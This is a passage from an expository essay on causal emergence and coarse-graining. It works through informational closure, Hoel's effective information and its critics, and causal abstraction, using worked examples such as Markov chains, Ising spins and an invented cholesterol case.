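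Parity is closed under both rules. Under rule 150, with a random starting pattern, it preserves one bit of information about the start, because it has two causal states and each leads only to itself. On a ring of four cells, the microstate carries four bits forward, and parity is one of them. Under rule 60, parity has a single causal state and carries no information. Rosas and colleagues call such a level computationally trivial.

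An observer who watched only one run couldn't tell the two cases apart, because the parity would be constant in both. The difference appears only across runs that start from different patterns, so whether closure is trivial depends on the range of starting conditions as well as on the rule.

Pure noise is also informationally closed. If someone records the weather together with coin tosses, the sequence of tosses is closed because neither past tosses nor the weather helps predict the next one. Rosas and colleagues deal with this by comparing ε-machines. The coin's ε-machine has one state, like that of a record that never changes, so they count both as performing no computation. They also count two exact copies of one process as a single level. Erik Hoel makes a broader objection, that closure doesn't measure how much a level contributes causally.

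### The energy of a magnet

In the Ising model, a magnet consists of spins that each point up or down. Under Glauber dynamics, a randomly chosen spin flips at each step with a probability that depends on how much the flip would change the energy. Rosas and colleagues report that the energy has causal and computational closure. They assume that rearranging the spins never changes the energy, as when every spin interacts equally with every other.

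Under this assumption, the energy depends only on the number of up spins, and that number is closed for the same reason the count of molecules is. *Entropy-driven cutoff phenomena* (2011) likewise reduces the fully connected Ising model to a chain that tracks only the magnetisation. Without an external field, reversing every spin leaves the energy and the dynamics unchanged. Arrangements with the same energy therefore behave alike, so the energy is closed too.

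With an external field, the assumption isn't always enough. For example, if four fully connected spins are in a downward field as strong as the interaction between a pair, an arrangement with two spins up and two down has the same energy as one with three up and one down. Flipping either up spin in the first arrangement leads to the next lower energy, but in the second, only flipping the down spin does. The chance of reaching the lower energy is therefore twice as high from the first arrangement, so the energy isn't closed, although the number of up spins still is.

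The result doesn't hold when spins interact only with their nearest neighbours. Kabernik (2018), in *Quantum Coarse-Graining, Symmetries and Reducibility of Dynamics*, tests rings of such spins. The energy is closed in a ring of three, where every spin is next to every other, but not in a ring of four. The middle energy level of the ring of four contains 12 arrangements. In eight of them, one spin points the opposite way to the other three. These move to the lower energy at rate 1 + γ and to the higher one at rate 1 − γ, where γ depends on the temperature. In the other four, two neighbouring spins point up and the other two down. Both rates are zero for these because no single flip changes the energy.

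Kabernik finds a finer grouping that gives closure for a ring of any size. Two arrangements belong to the same group if rotating the ring, reversing every spin, or doing both can turn one into the other. A ring of four spins has four of these groups, only one more than its number of energy levels, but a ring of 20 spins has 26,272 groups and 11 energy levels.

On a square grid, energy and magnetisation together still don't form a closed description. Ferreira and Toral (2007), in *Projected single-spin flip dynamics in the Ising Model*, note that memory terms like those of the Mori-Zwanzig equation remain. They drop these terms and find that magnetisation alone still gives reasonably accurate estimates of how the slowest relaxation time grows with grid size. Kabernik also remarks that in a very large ring, almost all arrangements with the same energy have the same rates, so the energy may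 be nearly closed. Rosas and colleagues define closure as either exact or absent, so their definition doesn't distinguish near-closure from no closure.

### Measuring the departure from closure

Barnett and Seth (2021), in *Dynamical independence*, supply a graded measure. For a macro level that groups microstates, it is

T = H(next macrostate | macro past) − H(next macrostate | micro past).

T is the uncertainty about the next macrostate that micro-level knowledge would remove. If T is zero, the macro level is *dynamically independent*, also called informationally closed. If T is zero at every step, micro-level knowledge can't help predict a longer sequence of macrostates either, so checking one step ahead is enough.

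The measure gives these values for some of the earlier examples:

| Macro-level record | Uncertainty from its own past (bits) | Removed by micro-level knowledge (bits) | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad or nice in Oz | 0.649 | 0 | 0% |
| The fly's room | 0.081 | 0.010 | 12% |
| Wet or dry in Oz | 0.949 | 0.025 | 3% |
| Chain with states 2 and 3 merged | 0.801 | 0.169 | 21% |
| The dealer's coin | 1 | 1 | 100% |

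Measured in bits, the fly's room is closer to closure than the wet-or-dry record. But the fly changes rooms so rarely that there is little uncertainty about which room it will be in next, and micro-level knowledge removes a larger share of that uncertainty than it does for the wet-or-dry record. A small T therefore needs to be compared with the initial uncertainty.

Barnett and Seth use a galaxy to illustrate full independence. The future average position of its stars and their total momentum can be predicted from the current values of these two quantities, whatever the individual stars do. An arbitrary combination of the stars' positions and speeds would almost certainly lack this property. Because exact independence may not exist at any scale in complex systems, Barnett and Seth propose searching each scale for the variables with the smallest T.

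For linear systems, they compare the number of equations with the number of unknowns to work out when exact independence is likely. Suppose the micro level has n variables and the macro level consists of m weighted sums of them. The choice of sums has m(n − m) free parameters. If the next microstate depends on the last p microstates, independence imposes pm(n − m) equations on those parameters. When p is 1, there are as many equations as unknowns, so solutions normally exist, although some involve complex numbers and don't describe real-valued variables. When p is 2 or more, there are more equations than unknowns, so normally no solution exists.

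Exact closure is even harder to achieve in a deterministic system. The microstate then leaves no uncertainty about the macro level's future, so the macro level is closed only if its own past also predicts that future perfectly. The review *Emergence* (2025) gives equilibrium thermodynamics and fluid dynamics as examples of informational closure. In real gases and liquids, closure can only be approximate, because thermodynamic quantities fluctuate slightly in ways that their own past doesn't predict.

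A newer measure uses the worst case instead of the average. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, use category theory to compare two procedures. One runs the micro-level dynamics and then coarse-grains the result, while the other coarse-grains first and then runs the macro-level dynamics. The *closure defect* is the largest difference between the two results over a chosen set of starting states. A description is approximately closed if its defect is below a chosen tolerance. For the merged states 2 and 3, the forecast chance of leaving is off by 0.2 in either state. The definition is useful and very general, but Liu and Zhang prove no new theorem about which coarse-grainings are closed. They treat a small defect as a check on a model's accuracy, not as evidence of emergence.

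### What "causal" closure says about control

In the gas, causal closure meant that setting z gave as much control as possible over later values of z. As with causal states, this holds only if the micro level includes everything relevant. Rosas and colleagues say that "causal" should otherwise be understood in the sense of the economist Clive Granger, in which one thing causes another if its past improves predictions of the other.

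Suppose a hidden timer turns on all the lamps in a street at seven every evening. The micro level records which lamps are lit, and the macro level records whether any are. After watching for a few days, someone could predict the macro level perfectly from its own past, so the macro level has informational and causal closure. But if someone lit a lamp by hand at noon, we would expect from the record that the street would stay lit, and we would be wrong if the timer switched the lamp off a minute later.

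*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) treats ε-machines as a special case of causal abstraction, which tests whether a macro-level model still matches the micro level when someone intervenes. Estimating closure from passive observation can't replace that test.

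## Does stronger causation at the macro level show that its categories are right?

A macro-level description is closed if it leaves out nothing that would help predict its own future. Hoel objected that closure doesn't measure how much a level contributes causally. His own measure, effective information (EI), can rise when states are grouped. If higher EI were a sign of the right categories, one could find them by searching for the grouping with the highest EI.

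### Effective information

EI is the mutual information between a system's present and next states when someone sets the present state at random, as in a randomised trial, with all states equally likely. It depends only on the transition probabilities, not on how often the system visits each state. In the long run only a fifth of days in Oz are nice, and at these long-run frequencies today's weather gives 0.12 bits about tomorrow's. EI is calculated with equal weights for rain, nice and snow, and comes to 0.150 bits.

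*Engineering Emergence* (Jansma and Hoel, 2025) points out that transition probabilities can stand in for the results of interventions only if there is no hidden factor, like the timer that controls the street lamps.

For n states, let H be the entropy of the next state overall, and let h be the average uncertainty about the next state once the present one is known. Then

EI = H − h

determinism = 1 − h/log₂ n

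degeneracy = 1 − H/log₂ n

EI = (determinism − degeneracy) × log₂ n.

Determinism is 1 if each state has only one possible successor, and 0 if every state is equally likely to lead to any state. Degeneracy is 1 if all states lead to the same successor, and 0 if all successors are equally common. Hoel calls determinism minus degeneracy the *effectiveness*.

Hoel's *A primer on causal emergence* illustrates these with a light switch. If the switch always works, EI is 1 bit. If the bulb stays off 20% of the time when the switch is up, EI falls to 0.61 bits. A dial with 256 settings that controls a bulb with 256 brightness levels has an effectiveness of 1, the same as the perfect switch, but its EI is 8 bits because it has more settings.

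### Eight states in two groups

*When the map is better than the territory* (Hoel, 2016) describes a chain of eight states. States 1 to 7 each lead to any of those seven with equal probability, and state 8 always leads to itself. If all eight present states are equally likely, so are all eight next states, and H is 3 bits. The average uncertainty h is 7/8 × log₂ 7, or 2.456 bits, so EI is 0.544 bits.

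Merging the first seven states gives a chain with two macrostates, each of which always leads to itself, so EI rises to 1 bit. Effectiveness rises from 0.18 to 1, which more than makes up for the smaller number of states. Hoel calls such a rise in EI *causal emergence*. As more states are added to a chain of this kind, the micro-level EI approaches zero, while the macro-level EI remains 1 bit.

The gain here comes from removing noise, but it can also come from removing degeneracy. If states 1 to 7 all move to state 1 instead, nothing is random, but the micro-level EI is again 0.544 bits because seven causes share one effect. In Hoel's larger example, a deterministic network of six AND gates, the best grouping raises EI from 2.43 to 3 bits.

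Grouping can raise EI even when the merged states differ. In another of Hoel's eight-state chains, the first seven states all have different transition probabilities, and grouping them raises EI from 0.81 to 1 bit. But the chain can't move from any of these seven states to the eighth, so the grouping is still strongly lumpable.

### A faulty grouping can score higher

Suppose we change the original chain so that state 7 moves to state 8 with probability 0.2 and otherwise moves to one of the first seven states with equal probability. Grouping the first seven states is no longer strongly lumpable, because state 7 can leave the group at the next step and the other six can't. Hoel defines setting a macrostate as setting each of its members equally often, so the chance of leaving the group in one step is 0.2/7, or about 3%.

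A better grouping keeps state 7 separate and merges only the first six, which behave identically. The table compares the scores of these groupings with those for Oz:

| Chain and grouping | Strongly lumpable? | EI (bits) | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leak, ungrouped | n/a | 0.544 | 0.181 |
| No leak, seven merged | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Leak, ungrouped | n/a | 0.520 | 0.173 |
| Leak, seven merged | No | 0.906 | 0.906 |
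| Leak, six merged | Yes | 0.730 | 0.461 |
| Oz, ungrouped | n/a | 0.150 | 0.095 |
| Oz, bad or nice | Yes | 0.138 | 0.138 |
| Oz, wet or dry | No | 0.011 | 0.011 |

With the leak, merging all seven states gives the highest score on both measures, even though it hides the fact that only one of them can leave the group. The leak lowers the score only from 1 to 0.906. If we make the leak larger, EI stays higher for the seven merged states than for the ungrouped chain until the leak probability reaches about 0.87. By then, the state that can leave almost always does so at the next step.

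A faulty grouping can also have a low EI. "Wet or dry" has an EI of 0.011 bits, far below "bad or nice". So EI is some evidence of whether a grouping is sound, but a high EI can't prove that it is.

The two measures also give conflicting results for "bad or nice", a description that preserves the dynamics exactly. Merging rain and snow into "bad" lowers EI but raises effectiveness. EI is the number of bits about the next state that someone fixes by choosing the present one, so having more states to choose from can raise it. Effectiveness is EI as a share of its possible maximum, which is lower for a description with fewer states. Differences between a group's members affect either measure only through the group's average.

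### Which starting distribution?

In *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)* (2017), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected that the gain comes from the choice of starting distribution, because Hoel uses two distributions that don't match. If all eight microstates are equally likely, the group of seven has probability 7/8, but the macro-level calculation gives it probability 1/2. Anyone who knows the microstate can work out the macrostate, so with matching distributions the microstate must give at least as much information as the macrostate.

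The eight-state chains bear this out. When the group as a whole has probability 1/2, its members share that equally:

| Chain | Starting distribution | Ungrouped (bits) | Seven merged (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leak | Equal odds for eight microstates | 0.544 | 0.544 |
| No leak | Equal odds for two macrostates | 1 | 1 |
| Leak | Equal odds for eight microstates | 0.520 | 0.446 |
| Leak | Equal odds for two macrostates | 0.948 | 0.906 |

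Grouping neither loses nor gains information when there is no leak, but with the leak it loses information under either distribution, because it treats state 7 like the other six. Matching the distributions removes the apparent advantage of the faulty grouping.

Hoel replies in the primer that matching distributions would make macro-level causation impossible to define on its own terms. To measure how a light switch affects a bulb, an experimenter would have to weight "up" and "down" by the number of arrangements of atoms that correspond to each. Real experimenters flip the switch up and down equally often, and randomised medical trials don't randomise over the microstates of patients' bodies. Hoel also considers a macro-level model that leaves out one of four elements. To match it, the micro-level model would have to leave out the same element, and would then no longer describe the micro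 level.

Hoel is right that equal odds for "up" and "down" are a sensible choice for studying a switch. But an experimenter who can set microstates can use the same odds, so this choice doesn't show that the macro level has more causal influence than the micro level. Aaronson stood by his objection after an earlier written reply from Hoel.

Hoel's own analogy with communication supports the same point. The *capacity* of a noisy channel is the most information it can carry per use under any way of choosing the inputs. Using every input equally often may not reach it. Hoel compares a macro-level description to an error-correcting code, which uses fewer distinct messages but transmits them reliably. In the eight-state chain without the leak, a sender who chooses between the group and state 8 transmits one bit per step without error.

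However, the capacity is a property of the micro-level channel, and Hoel accepts that no macro-level model can exceed it. Grouping can therefore improve on a uniform choice of microstates, but not on the best choice. Someone who can set microstates could choose between state 1 and state 8 and send a full bit even with the leak. Merging all seven states gives only 0.906 bits, because the sender can no longer avoid state 7.

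### What does setting a macrostate do?

Eberhardt and Lee (2022) raise a different problem in *Causal Emergence*. A macro-level intervention is ambiguous if its effect depends on how someone carries it out. In the example with the leak, if an experimenter puts the system in the group by setting it to state 1, it is certain to be in the group at the next step, but if they use state 7, the probability is only 0.8. Hoel's average of 97% matches neither case. Lowering someone's total cholesterol is ambiguous in the same way, because total cholesterol combines two kinds with different effects.

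Averaging can be reasonable. Causal models often average over people who respond differently to the same treatment, as a reviewer of Eberhardt and Lee's paper noted. Averaging becomes a problem when the treatment comes in different versions, because learning which version someone used then changes the expected effect. Hoel's rule, which sets every member of a category equally often, gives a definite number, but an actual intervention may not follow it.

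Eberhardt and Lee also show that the result can depend on whether categories are merged before or after the two-day probabilities are calculated. Suppose someone wants a model of every second day in Oz that distinguishes only wet from dry. Merging nice and snowy days first gives a 3/8 chance of rain the next day after a dry day, and applying this merged model twice gives a 0.422 chance of rain two days after a dry day. If the two-day probabilities are calculated from the full weather model first, the chance of rain is 0.375 after either a nice or a snowy day, and it stays the same when the two are merged.

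The answers differ because the merged model assumes an even split between nice and snowy days again at the second step, regardless of the weather in between. *Abstraction* (merging the states) and *marginalisation* (here, leaving out the day in between) don't commute, meaning that their order affects the result. The order makes no difference for "bad or nice", or for any other strongly lumpable grouping.

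The philosopher Joe Dewhurst (2020) questions what a higher EI means even when the intervention is clear. In *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, he distinguishes causal explanation from causal power. Setting a macrostate also sets some microstate, so a micro-level process underlies whatever follows at the macro level. Grouping the states changes the description but gives nothing in the system a new power. Dewhurst concludes that EI identifies descriptions that are more useful for prediction and intervention, which he thinks is valuable in itself.

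Hoel agrees that the micro level determines everything at the macro level, and says his theory involves nothing "spooky". He still holds that some levels of description capture a system's real causal structure better than others. He and Dewhurst therefore disagree about what EI measures, and no calculation of EI can settle that.

### Other measures of causation

In the primer, Hoel says a better objection than Aaronson's is to ask why anyone should trust EI over other measures. Comolatti and Hoel (2022) respond in *Causal Emergence Is Widespread Across Measures of Causation* by comparing a dozen measures from philosophy, psychology, statistics and other fields. Nearly all of them combine two quantities. The *sufficiency* of a cause c for an effect e is P(e|c), the chance that e follows c. The *necessity* of c is 1 minus the chance of e when something other than c occurs.

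Several of the measures are the same formula under different names. The philosopher Ellery Eells proposed taking the chance of the effect with the cause and subtracting its chance without the cause. This equals sufficiency plus necessity minus 1. The computer scientist Judea Pearl later arrived at the same formula, and two of his other measures also match earlier ones.

Comolatti and Hoel tested the measures on chains with 16 microstates in two groups of eight. Every step crosses from one group to the other, so at the macro level the system alternates between two states. They varied the noise and degeneracy at the micro level and tried three ways of weighting the possible causes: by how often they occur, equally, or equally among states similar to the actual one. Each method has drawbacks. Equal weights, for example, can make far-fetched alternatives count too much. If your plant dies because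 a friend forgot to water it, few people would say that the Queen of England caused its death, even though it would also have survived if she had watered it.

All the measures showed causal emergence in some conditions. Only one combination of measure and weighting never did: the system's overall EI with causes weighted by how often they occur. That combination is ordinary mutual information with matching distributions, and Aaronson's argument rules out any gain in it. Comolatti and Hoel reply that individual transitions still showed gains under that weighting, and that mutual information isn't usually considered a causal measure.

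The comparison shows that macro-level gains aren't unique to EI. It doesn't show that the measures can identify sound categories, because every chain in the test had a sound grouping built in. *Consilience in Causation* (2025), the published version, points out that the two groups preserve the dynamics regardless of the micro-level noise. The comparison therefore didn't test whether any of the measures would reject a grouping like the leaky one.

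### Causal Emergence 2.0

In *Now published*, Hoel acknowledges that the original mathematics had flaws and says that the new version of the theory moves beyond EI. *Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel, 2025) builds directly on sufficiency and necessity. For example, the room's temperature is necessary for a thermometer reading of 20 degrees, but no one exact arrangement of the room's molecules is, since many others would give the same reading.

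The new score for a level has two forms. The first is the level's average sufficiency plus its average necessity, minus 1. The second is determinism minus degeneracy, which is the old effectiveness. For the eight-state chain without the leak, the micro level scores 0.14 on the first form and 0.18 on the second, and merging the seven states raises both to 1.

Instead of choosing a single best level, Hoel follows a path from the micro level upwards, merging states step by step, and credits each level with the amount it adds to the score. In the eight-state chain without the leak, merging one more of the seven states at each step gives this:

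| Groups remaining | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 1 |

The total gain is 0.82, and the last merger accounts for about half of it. Hoel would call this structure top-heavy. He uses the entropy of the gains, which he calls *emergent complexity*, to measure how evenly they are spread. It was 1.67 bits for a system with two groups of four interchangeable states, and 2.07 bits for a similar system in which one state in each group behaved differently from the rest.

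A gain at an intermediate step doesn't mean its categories are natural. In the eight-state chain, merging states 1, 2 and 3 adds to the score, but merging 1, 2 and 4 would add exactly as much.

### What the consistency check adds

Before scoring a grouping, Hoel checks that it is consistent with the micro level. He starts a random walker from every microstate and compares the macro-level forecast with what the micro-level chain does over the next five steps. He rejects the grouping if the two differ at all. Since the macro-level probabilities are averages over the members of each group, a grouping can match the chain on the first of those steps only if it meets the Kemeny-Snell condition for strong lumpability.

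The check rejects the leaky group of seven, which we would have chosen by effectiveness alone. A walker that starts in state 7 has a 20% chance of leaving the group, but the macro-level forecast is 3%. Of the groupings that pass, the one with the highest effectiveness keeps state 7 separate and merges the other six, which is the grouping we want.

The check also deals with both of Eberhardt and Lee's objections. If every member of a group has the same macro-level effects, it doesn't matter which member an experimenter uses, and merging states before or after skipping a day gives the same result.

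Hoel nevertheless argues that consistency, lumpability and causal closure are insufficient because they identify valid compressions of the micro level without showing that the macro level adds anything causally. If eight states each lead only to themselves, for example, any grouping of them is lumpable, but the micro level already has the maximum causal score of 1, so grouping can't improve it. This is a fair point about lumpability, but the leaky chain shows that a gain in the causal score doesn't make a compression valid.

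The new version answers part of Aaronson's objection. Hoel still recommends equal odds at each level, but the macro level can now show a gain even when the distributions at the two levels match. In his example, eight states form two blocks of four, and each state moves with equal odds to any state in its own block. Giving the eight states equal odds also gives the two blocks equal odds, so the distributions match. EI is 1 bit at both levels, so there is no emergence under the old theory, but effectiveness rises from 1/3 for the states to 1 for the blocks.

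The information is the same at both levels, though, and only the divisor changes, from log₂ 8 = 3 to log₂ 2 = 1. Whenever the distributions match, merging states can't increase the information, so any rise in effectiveness must come from the smaller divisor. Sufficiency also rises, because a state has only a 1/4 chance of leading to a particular member of its block but is certain to lead to some member. The macro-level forecast is more reliable because it is less specific, and anyone with the micro-level description can make the same forecast by adding up probabilities.

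### Scoring every grouping

A single path leaves out most of the possible groupings, but Jansma and Hoel compare all of them. They score each grouping by how much its effectiveness exceeds that of the most effective finer grouping it can be built from. Most groupings score zero. In one six-state system, effectiveness was 0.63 at the micro level and 0.84 when the states were merged into suitable pairs, but only 0.13 for another grouping with the same number of groups.

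In a five-state example, one state feeds into a cycle of two, which feeds into two final states. Only five of the 52 partitions earn any credit, and the one that separates the source, the cycle and the final states earns the most. Jansma and Hoel also design systems in which only one grouping earns credit, using cycles in which each state usually leads to the next but sometimes repeats. Merging states within a cycle brings a gain only if the whole cycle is merged.

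Jansma and Hoel say that the new theory answers earlier mathematical criticisms. They also drop the consistency check, reporting without published data that it made no significant difference to their results. That may be true of the systems they studied, but the check makes a large difference in the leaky chain, because merging all seven states has an effectiveness of 0.906 and no finer grouping can exceed 0.63. Without the check, the faulty grouping gets credit again, and Eberhardt and Lee's objections still apply.

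### Comparing the whole with its parts

Fernando Rosas, Pedro Mediano and colleagues proposed another account of causal emergence in *Reconciling emergences* (2020). They ask whether a macro-level variable gives information about the future that no single part of the system gives on its own. If V is the variable now, V′ is the same variable later, and X₁, X₂ and so on are the parts now, a sufficient condition for emergence is that

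Ψ = I(V;V′) − Σ I(Xⱼ;V′)

is above zero. The comparison is with the parts taken one at a time, not with the complete microstate, so it doesn't conflict with Aaronson's argument.

Parity under rule 150 is a clear example. In a ring of four cells with a random starting pattern, the current parity determines the next parity, but a single cell gives no information about it, so Ψ is 1 bit.

The calculation normally uses the distribution of states the system actually produces. Hoel objects that a causal measure shouldn't depend on how varied the data happen to be. A reviewer of Eberhardt and Lee's paper thought Hoel's approach was suited to studying a mechanism in itself, and that of Rosas and colleagues to studying what a system actually does.

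Emergence in this sense doesn't guarantee a sound category either. Suppose a rule preserves the parity of a ring of four cells, except that all zeros always becomes odd. With a random starting pattern, the present parity provides 0.72 bits of information about the next parity, and each cell provides about 0.01 bits. Ψ is still 0.67 bits, so parity counts as emergent. Yet the category "even" now includes one arrangement that always turns odd and seven that always stay even.

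## Can a category that predicts well mislead someone who acts on it?

A category can forecast well and still be a poor guide to action. A low barometer reading is a good sign of a storm, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause one. Researchers write the forecast as P(storm | low reading) and the result of acting as P(storm | do(low reading)), where "do" means someone sets the reading. The two probabilities differ because air pressure affects both the needle and the weather. This is called *confounding*, and a randomised experiment removes it.

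Randomisation doesn't remove *ambiguity*, which Eberhardt and Lee raised as a problem for effective information. Their example, total cholesterol, comes from earlier work on causal inference.

### One total, two effects

In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (2004), Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines imagine researchers who find that high cholesterol is associated with heart disease and recommend diets that lower it. The researchers don't know that there are two kinds of cholesterol, LDL, which in the example causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it. Diets change LDL and HDL in different proportions, so experiments with different diets give different results.

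The risks below are the example's invented figures, not medical data. The population shares follow from its assumptions that 20% of people have high HDL and, independently, 40% have high LDL:

| HDL | LDL | Total | Share of people | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 48% | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 12% | 10% |
| Low | High | Medium | 32% | 80% |
| High | High | High | 8% | 30% |

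Someone who knows only a patient's total cholesterol can forecast a risk of 40% if it is low, 61% if it is medium and 30% if it is high. These forecasts are right on average as long as nobody intervenes. But a doctor could move a patient from a low total to a medium one by raising HDL, which cuts the risk from 40% to 10%, or by raising LDL, which doubles it to 80%. "Set total cholesterol to medium" therefore doesn't specify a single intervention, and the forecast of 61% is wrong for both ways of doing it.

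A randomised trial might not expose the problem. If every patient received the same drug, the trial would produce one clear result but would not show that another drug could have the opposite effect. Spirtes and Scheines say that, without further information, the most informative answer is the whole range of possible effects.

They also describe a case where total cholesterol is enough to predict the risk after treatment. If the risk is 30% for both ways of reaching a medium total, it doesn't matter which kind of cholesterol the doctor raises. But the same treatment can still have an ambiguous effect on another disease in the example, which 90% of people with high HDL get, compared with 20% of those with low HDL. The risk of that disease depends on how the total reached medium.

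Even an ambiguous total, such as total cholesterol, can be worth recording. *Causal Models with Constraints* (2023) points out that LDL is hard to measure directly, so doctors estimate it from total cholesterol, HDL and triglycerides.

### Grouping states by their effects

Causal feature learning avoids ambiguous categories by grouping detailed states according to what happens when someone sets them. Let i be a detailed input, such as an image, and j a detailed response, such as the activity of many neurons. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2016), in *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, define two partitions of the inputs. Inputs i₁ and i₂ are in the same class of the *observational partition* if, for every response j,

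P(j | i₁) = P(j | i₂).

They are in the same class of the *causal partition* if, for every j,

P(j | man(i₁)) = P(j | man(i₂)),

where man(i) means that an experimenter produces input i. The definitions resemble that of a causal state, and the method grew out of computational mechanics. For the barometer, the observational partition separates low readings from high ones, but the causal partition has a single class, because moving the needle never changes the weather.

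The *causal coarsening theorem* says that the causal partition may merge observational classes, as it does for the barometer, but almost never splits one. *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (2014) proved a first version for images and a single chosen behaviour, and later work by the same researchers extended it to detailed responses. The theorem reduces the number of experiments needed. If a million images fall into ten observational classes, an experimenter can test one image from each class and merge the classes that have the same effect.

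The theorem assumes that inputs and responses are discrete, with any number of values, and that responses don't cause inputs. It allows hidden common causes. The word "almost" allows for coincidences in which confounding exactly cancels a real effect. Suppose a drug halves everyone's risk of death, from 10% to 5% in mild cases and from 40% to 20% in severe ones. If two thirds of treated patients and a sixth of untreated patients are severe cases, 15% of each group die. Treatment and no treatment are then in the same observational class, although their effects differ.

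If the share of severe cases among the treated were 60% instead, their death rate would be 14%, and the classes would separate. The proof expresses such a coincidence as a polynomial equation in the system's probabilities, whose solutions take up no volume in the space of possible systems. But near-coincidences do take up volume, and researchers would need about a million patients in each group to tell a death rate of 15% from one of 14.9%. Partial cancellation is plausible because doctors often give drugs to sicker patients.

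Chalupka and colleagues also assume that the inputs are detailed enough that no recorded state lumps together states with different effects. They leave open what happens when this assumption fails. Data that contain only total cholesterol violate it, so someone who uses them can't rely on the theorem.

To test the method, they simulated 100 neurons that respond to images. A horizontal bar makes half of the neurons produce a pulse with probability 0.8, and a vertical bar makes the same half produce a 30 Hz rhythm with probability 0.8. These are the resulting odds:

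| Image contains | Neither response | Pulse only | Rhythm only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither bar | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Horizontal bar | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Vertical bar | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Both bars | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.64 |

The other half of the neurons fall into their own rhythm half the time, regardless of the image. An algorithm that only grouped similar recordings would split each true class in two because of this irrelevant rhythm. The method recovered the four kinds of image and the four kinds of response from 10,000 images and their responses, with probabilities very close to those in the table. The test was easy in one respect, because the researchers knew the right features and made 2,500 images of each kind.

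In the simulation, an image with a vertical bar produces a pulse with probability 0.8 if it also has a horizontal bar and 0 if it doesn't. "Contains a vertical bar" is therefore an ambiguous category for someone who wants to produce the pulse, although it is a sound one for someone who wants to produce the rhythm.

### Two routes to the same answer

*Causal abstraction* extends the idea to models with many variables. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, require that intervening and then coarse-graining give the same result as coarse-graining and then intervening. For every allowed micro-level intervention i,

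τ(P_micro under do(i)) = P_macro under do(ω(i)).

Here τ is the coarse-graining, and ω translates each micro-level intervention into a macro-level one. Lumpability requires a similar agreement, but for a time step instead of an intervention.

Changing an average can have a predictable effect even when there are several ways to change it. Suppose two donors support three charities. The first donor splits each pound into 50p, 30p and 20p for the three charities, and the second splits it into 10p, 10p and 80p. If someone sets the average gift at £90, the donors give £180 in total and the charities receive £60 on average, whichever donor pays. The macro-level rule "average receipt = 2/3 × average gift" therefore agrees with the micro level, because every pound given adds the same amount to the charities' total. If the second donor's bank kept a tenth of each gift, the average receipt would be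 £60 if the first donor gave the full £180 but £54 if the second did, so the average gift would no longer determine the average receipt.

Total cholesterol fails in the same way. Raising HDL alone leads to a risk of 10%, and raising LDL alone leads to a risk of 80%, but the macro-level model treats both as "set the total to medium" and can assign only one risk to that action. According to Rubenstein and colleagues, real diet experiments once reached opposite conclusions about whether higher total cholesterol raises or lowers the risk.

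Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, object that this definition is too permissive because the modeller can choose ω freely. For example, suppose a switch controls a lamp in one model, but the two are unconnected in another. If the only allowed interventions are to set the switch in the first model and to set both the switch and the lamp to matching positions in the second, each model counts as an abstraction of the other. Beckers and Halpern instead let τ determine ω, so setting only the switch in one model must correspond to setting only the switch in the other. The models then give different results for the lamp. They also require every macrostate to correspond to some microstate, and the two routes to give the same result under all background conditions.

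Their *strong* abstraction also requires every conceivable macro-level intervention to have a micro-level counterpart, which rules out some sensible descriptions. For example, an object's kinetic and potential energy depend on its speed, height and mass. Setting only the mass fixes neither energy, but the energies are still a valid abstraction for someone who always sets all three, because that fixes both.

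Recent work has made the test more general. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) uses category theory to restate it as a match between each macro-level mechanism and the mechanisms of the corresponding cluster of micro-level variables. The definitions in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) cover most kinds of causal model, provided no variable is fundamentally hidden. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) includes interventions that modify an existing mechanism instead of replacing it.

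### Can ordinary practice settle the ambiguity?

Most everyday categories would fail an exact test, yet people act on them successfully. One explanation is that the ordinary ways of changing a category produce similar mixtures of microstates. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (2021) formalizes this with an *intervention kernel*, a description of how people carry out each macro-level intervention at the micro level. If doctors prescribe only diets with similar effects on LDL and HDL, a model that uses total cholesterol has a smaller error than it would if they could prescribe any diet.

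Suppose every available treatment that brings total cholesterol to medium in the invented population does so by raising HDL in 70–75% of patients and LDL in the rest. The risk after treatment is then between 27.5% and 31%, so "set the total to medium" is precise enough to be useful for these treatments.

The defence fails when someone finds a new way to change total cholesterol. A drug that raises only LDL gives a risk of 80%, which no one could have predicted from experience with the old treatments. Anyone who pursues a target in the easiest way may likewise end up with an unusual mixture of the underlying components.

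A category that predicts well can also mislead when the mixture in the data differs from the one that treatment produces. Only 27% of untreated people with a medium total have high HDL, so someone relying on their data would expect a risk of 61%, about twice the risk after treatment. Some researchers define the effect of an aggregate by its naturally occurring mixture. Tsao, Muandet and colleagues (2026) warn in *Lost in Aggregation* that observing a value when it occurs naturally differs from setting it, because confounding may remain. There is also no natural mixture to use if a policy aims for a value that has never occurred.

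Even the direction of causation between two averages can depend on which actions are available. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) shows this for averages over cases in which the influence runs in different directions. Suppose wages drive prices in one industry, while prices drive wages in another. A government that can intervene only in the first industry will find that average wages affect average prices and not the reverse, while one that can intervene only in the second will find the opposite.

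### Estimating the effect of an aggregate

When researchers can't run a trial, they often use an *instrument*, something that changes the treatment and is related to the outcome only through it. Economists have used quarter of birth as an instrument to estimate how education affects wages. But "years of education" combines many kinds of learning, which may affect wages differently.

Tsao and colleagues work out what such a study measures when all the relations are linear. Let the aggregate be A = Σ αⱼAⱼ, where each component Aⱼ has effect βⱼ on the outcome, and the instrument has effect δⱼ on that component. Let dⱼ be the average change in component j when a policy raises A by one unit. Then

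estimate = Σ βⱼδⱼ / Σ αⱼδⱼ

effect of the policy = Σ βⱼdⱼ.

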